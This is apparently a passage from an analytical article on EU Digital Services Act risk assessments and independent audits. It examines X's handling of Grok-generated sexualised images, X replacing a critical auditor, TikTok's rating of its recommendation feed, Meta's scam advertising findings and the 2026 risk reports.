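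### Grok and the missing assessment

The most serious test of the pre-launch duty concerns Grok, the AI chatbot on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could upload photos of real people for Grok to alter, and people used this to make sexualised images, including images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

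On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. The second question should be easier to answer, since X either sent the assessment in time or did not. X could still argue that it didn't have to send one because the functions were not likely to have a critical impact when it launched them.

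Vergnolle examined three of X's annual risk assessments and found that none had assessed Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also analysed how Grok and X are connected, and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might argue that it is a separate service. The assessments would be of little use if platforms could choose which connected services to leave out.

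X's 2026 report goes a little further. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that X now acknowledges AI can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X treats this mostly as a risk from images that people make elsewhere.

The audit did not help either. *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, by the accounting firm BDO, covers August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, a period that ended before the scandal. BDO reached no conclusion on X's risk assessment because the Commission was investigating it. BDO also recorded no changes to the audited systems and functions during those ten months, which is hard to believe of a large social network. Without recorded changes, BDO had no launches to check against the pre-launch duty.

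The investigation was still open when Vergnolle published the article on December 3, 2026, so the case had not established whether X broke the law or what the Commission would accept as an adequate assessment of a chatbot.

An earlier case involved TikTok Lite Rewards, a programme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos. TikTok withdrew it from the EU in 2024, and Albert cites the withdrawal as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks the assessment before launch. TikTok could end the programme, but X can't recall images that people have already copied and shared.

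Despite this precedent, auditors were vague about when the pre-launch duty applies. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment, but did not identify any feature that should have had one. For a better check, the auditor could obtain a list of every feature launched during the year, compare it with the app's public update history, and ask for a dated assessment of each feature or a written reason why none was necessary. This would reveal missing assessments, though not whether the completed ones were any good.

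### What happens to a critical auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on a platform's management of systemic risks. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithm, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, when leaving the posts up could also create risks.

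X declined to follow the recommendations on risk management, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions, including the central ones on risk. It reached positive conclusions on 51 others, some with comments. For the remaining 14, the company had reported no relevant events, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes.

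One of those 14 is the rule about users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X apparently had no such cases in ten months, possibly because of how it defines "frequently". If so, this is another example of how much depends on the company's own definitions.

BDO gave a negative overall opinion because it could not test everything, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. FTI had found specific faults, but X could learn almost nothing about what to fix from BDO's negative opinion.

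We can't be sure why X changed firms. The Act doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and AliExpress also changed. Albert argues that X chose a firm it could expect to withhold its opinion, and the timing fits this explanation. Whatever X's motive was, a platform that dislikes an auditor's conclusions can hire another firm the following year.

FTI lost one client after a critical report, but it kept Pornhub. It audited the pornography site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors, then did so again in 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across the whole site, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected this reasoning, but Pornhub kept its policy, so even repeated negative opinions from an auditor may not change what a platform does.

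A regulator could reduce the pressure on auditors by appointing them itself or by requiring its approval before a platform replaces one. At the least, a new auditor should have to report on each of the previous auditor's negative findings and say whether the platform has fixed the problem.

### TikTok's rating of its own feed

In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of a "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, for example, the more of them TikTok's algorithm recommends. TikTok disputes the findings (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026), and the Commission has not made a final decision.

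*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that TikTok discussed "Concentrated Content" in its 2025 assessment and acknowledged that repeated viewing could harm people even if each video complied with the rules. But TikTok rated this risk as part of a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and excessive use. It rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, then judged that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from medium-high to medium.

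TikTok's evidence for lowering this rating is weak. Its main safeguard is software that spreads out similar videos, but the company did not disclose how much repetition the software allows. As evidence, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals can't show whether the software works, because the software acts on videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also counted how many people used its well-being tools, which doesn't show whether the tools helped.

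An auditor could test the safeguard directly by creating 200 accounts, having each watch ten videos about weight loss, and then switching on the spreading software for half the accounts. TikTok would have a good argument for lowering the rating if similar videos made up 30% of the next 100 recommendations without the software and 10% with it, but not if the share fell only to 28%. The company could run the same test before launching a new version of the feed.

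### Meta's four assessments

On December 3, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced similar findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission, millions of these advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images to make it look as if public figures had made money from an investment.

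Meta named scam advertising as a risk in its assessments, but the Commission considers the company's analysis inadequate. It believes Meta misjudged how severe and how likely the harm was, and failed to examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly. The risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, which the Commission takes as evidence that the company had not learned from experience. The Commission also criticises Meta for weak detection of fake accounts and poor tools for reporting scams.

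Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Billions of views show that the problem is large, but they don't show how well Meta screens advertisements. To judge that, auditors would need samples of ads from before and after moderation, as with ordinary posts. Four years of such samples would have shown whether Meta's safeguards were improving.

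### New risks in the 2026 reports

The 2026 risk assessments cover more than the earlier ones. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Published guidelines seem to influence what platforms assess, though listing more risks doesn't mean that platforms have reduced them.

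TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. This figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled. If there were 80 million AI-generated videos in total, TikTok labelled nearly all of them, but if there were 300 million, it missed about three-quarters. An auditor could estimate the total by having people examine a random sample of unlabelled videos, though they may also fail to recognise the best AI-generated ones.

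### Paperwork or a useful record?

Holznagel and Albert both criticise the audits for concentrating on procedures. The evidence supports them on the most important duties, where auditors mostly checked whether risk assessments existed and followed a process, even though the substance of TikTok's medium rating and X's low one needed to be challenged. Albert fears that even a critical audit like FTI's could encourage platforms to produce better documents rather than safer products.

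The audits worked better where an obligation was specific. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found that the audit reports on 19 services revealed significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties. Auditors can check a published number against company records, as in a financial audit, but they have no comparable record of how much harm a recommendation algorithm causes.

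Risk assessments can also be useful to a regulator even if nobody challenged them at the time, because a platform that describes a risk in writing can't easily claim later that it was unaware of the risk. The Commission used Meta's four assessments to argue that the company had known about scam advertising for years. It also analysed TikTok's assessments for earlier preliminary findings on addictive design (European Commission, February 2026). TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

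Those documents, however, were the platforms' own risk assessments, not the independent audits. The Commission's announcements of its February findings on TikTok and December findings on Meta listed internal documents, company replies and outside evidence among its sources, but did not specifically mention audit reports. The lists may be incomplete. Still, the public evidence that risk assessments help regulators is stronger than the evidence that audits do. Auditors could change this by testing the claims that a platform's ratings depend on, and by continuing to test them when the Commission opens an investigation.

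A record also produces results slowly. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. The pre-launch assessment could work much faster, because the platform has to send it to the Commission before deploying the feature. Officials could then object while the company can still change the feature, if the company sends the assessment and someone reads it in time.
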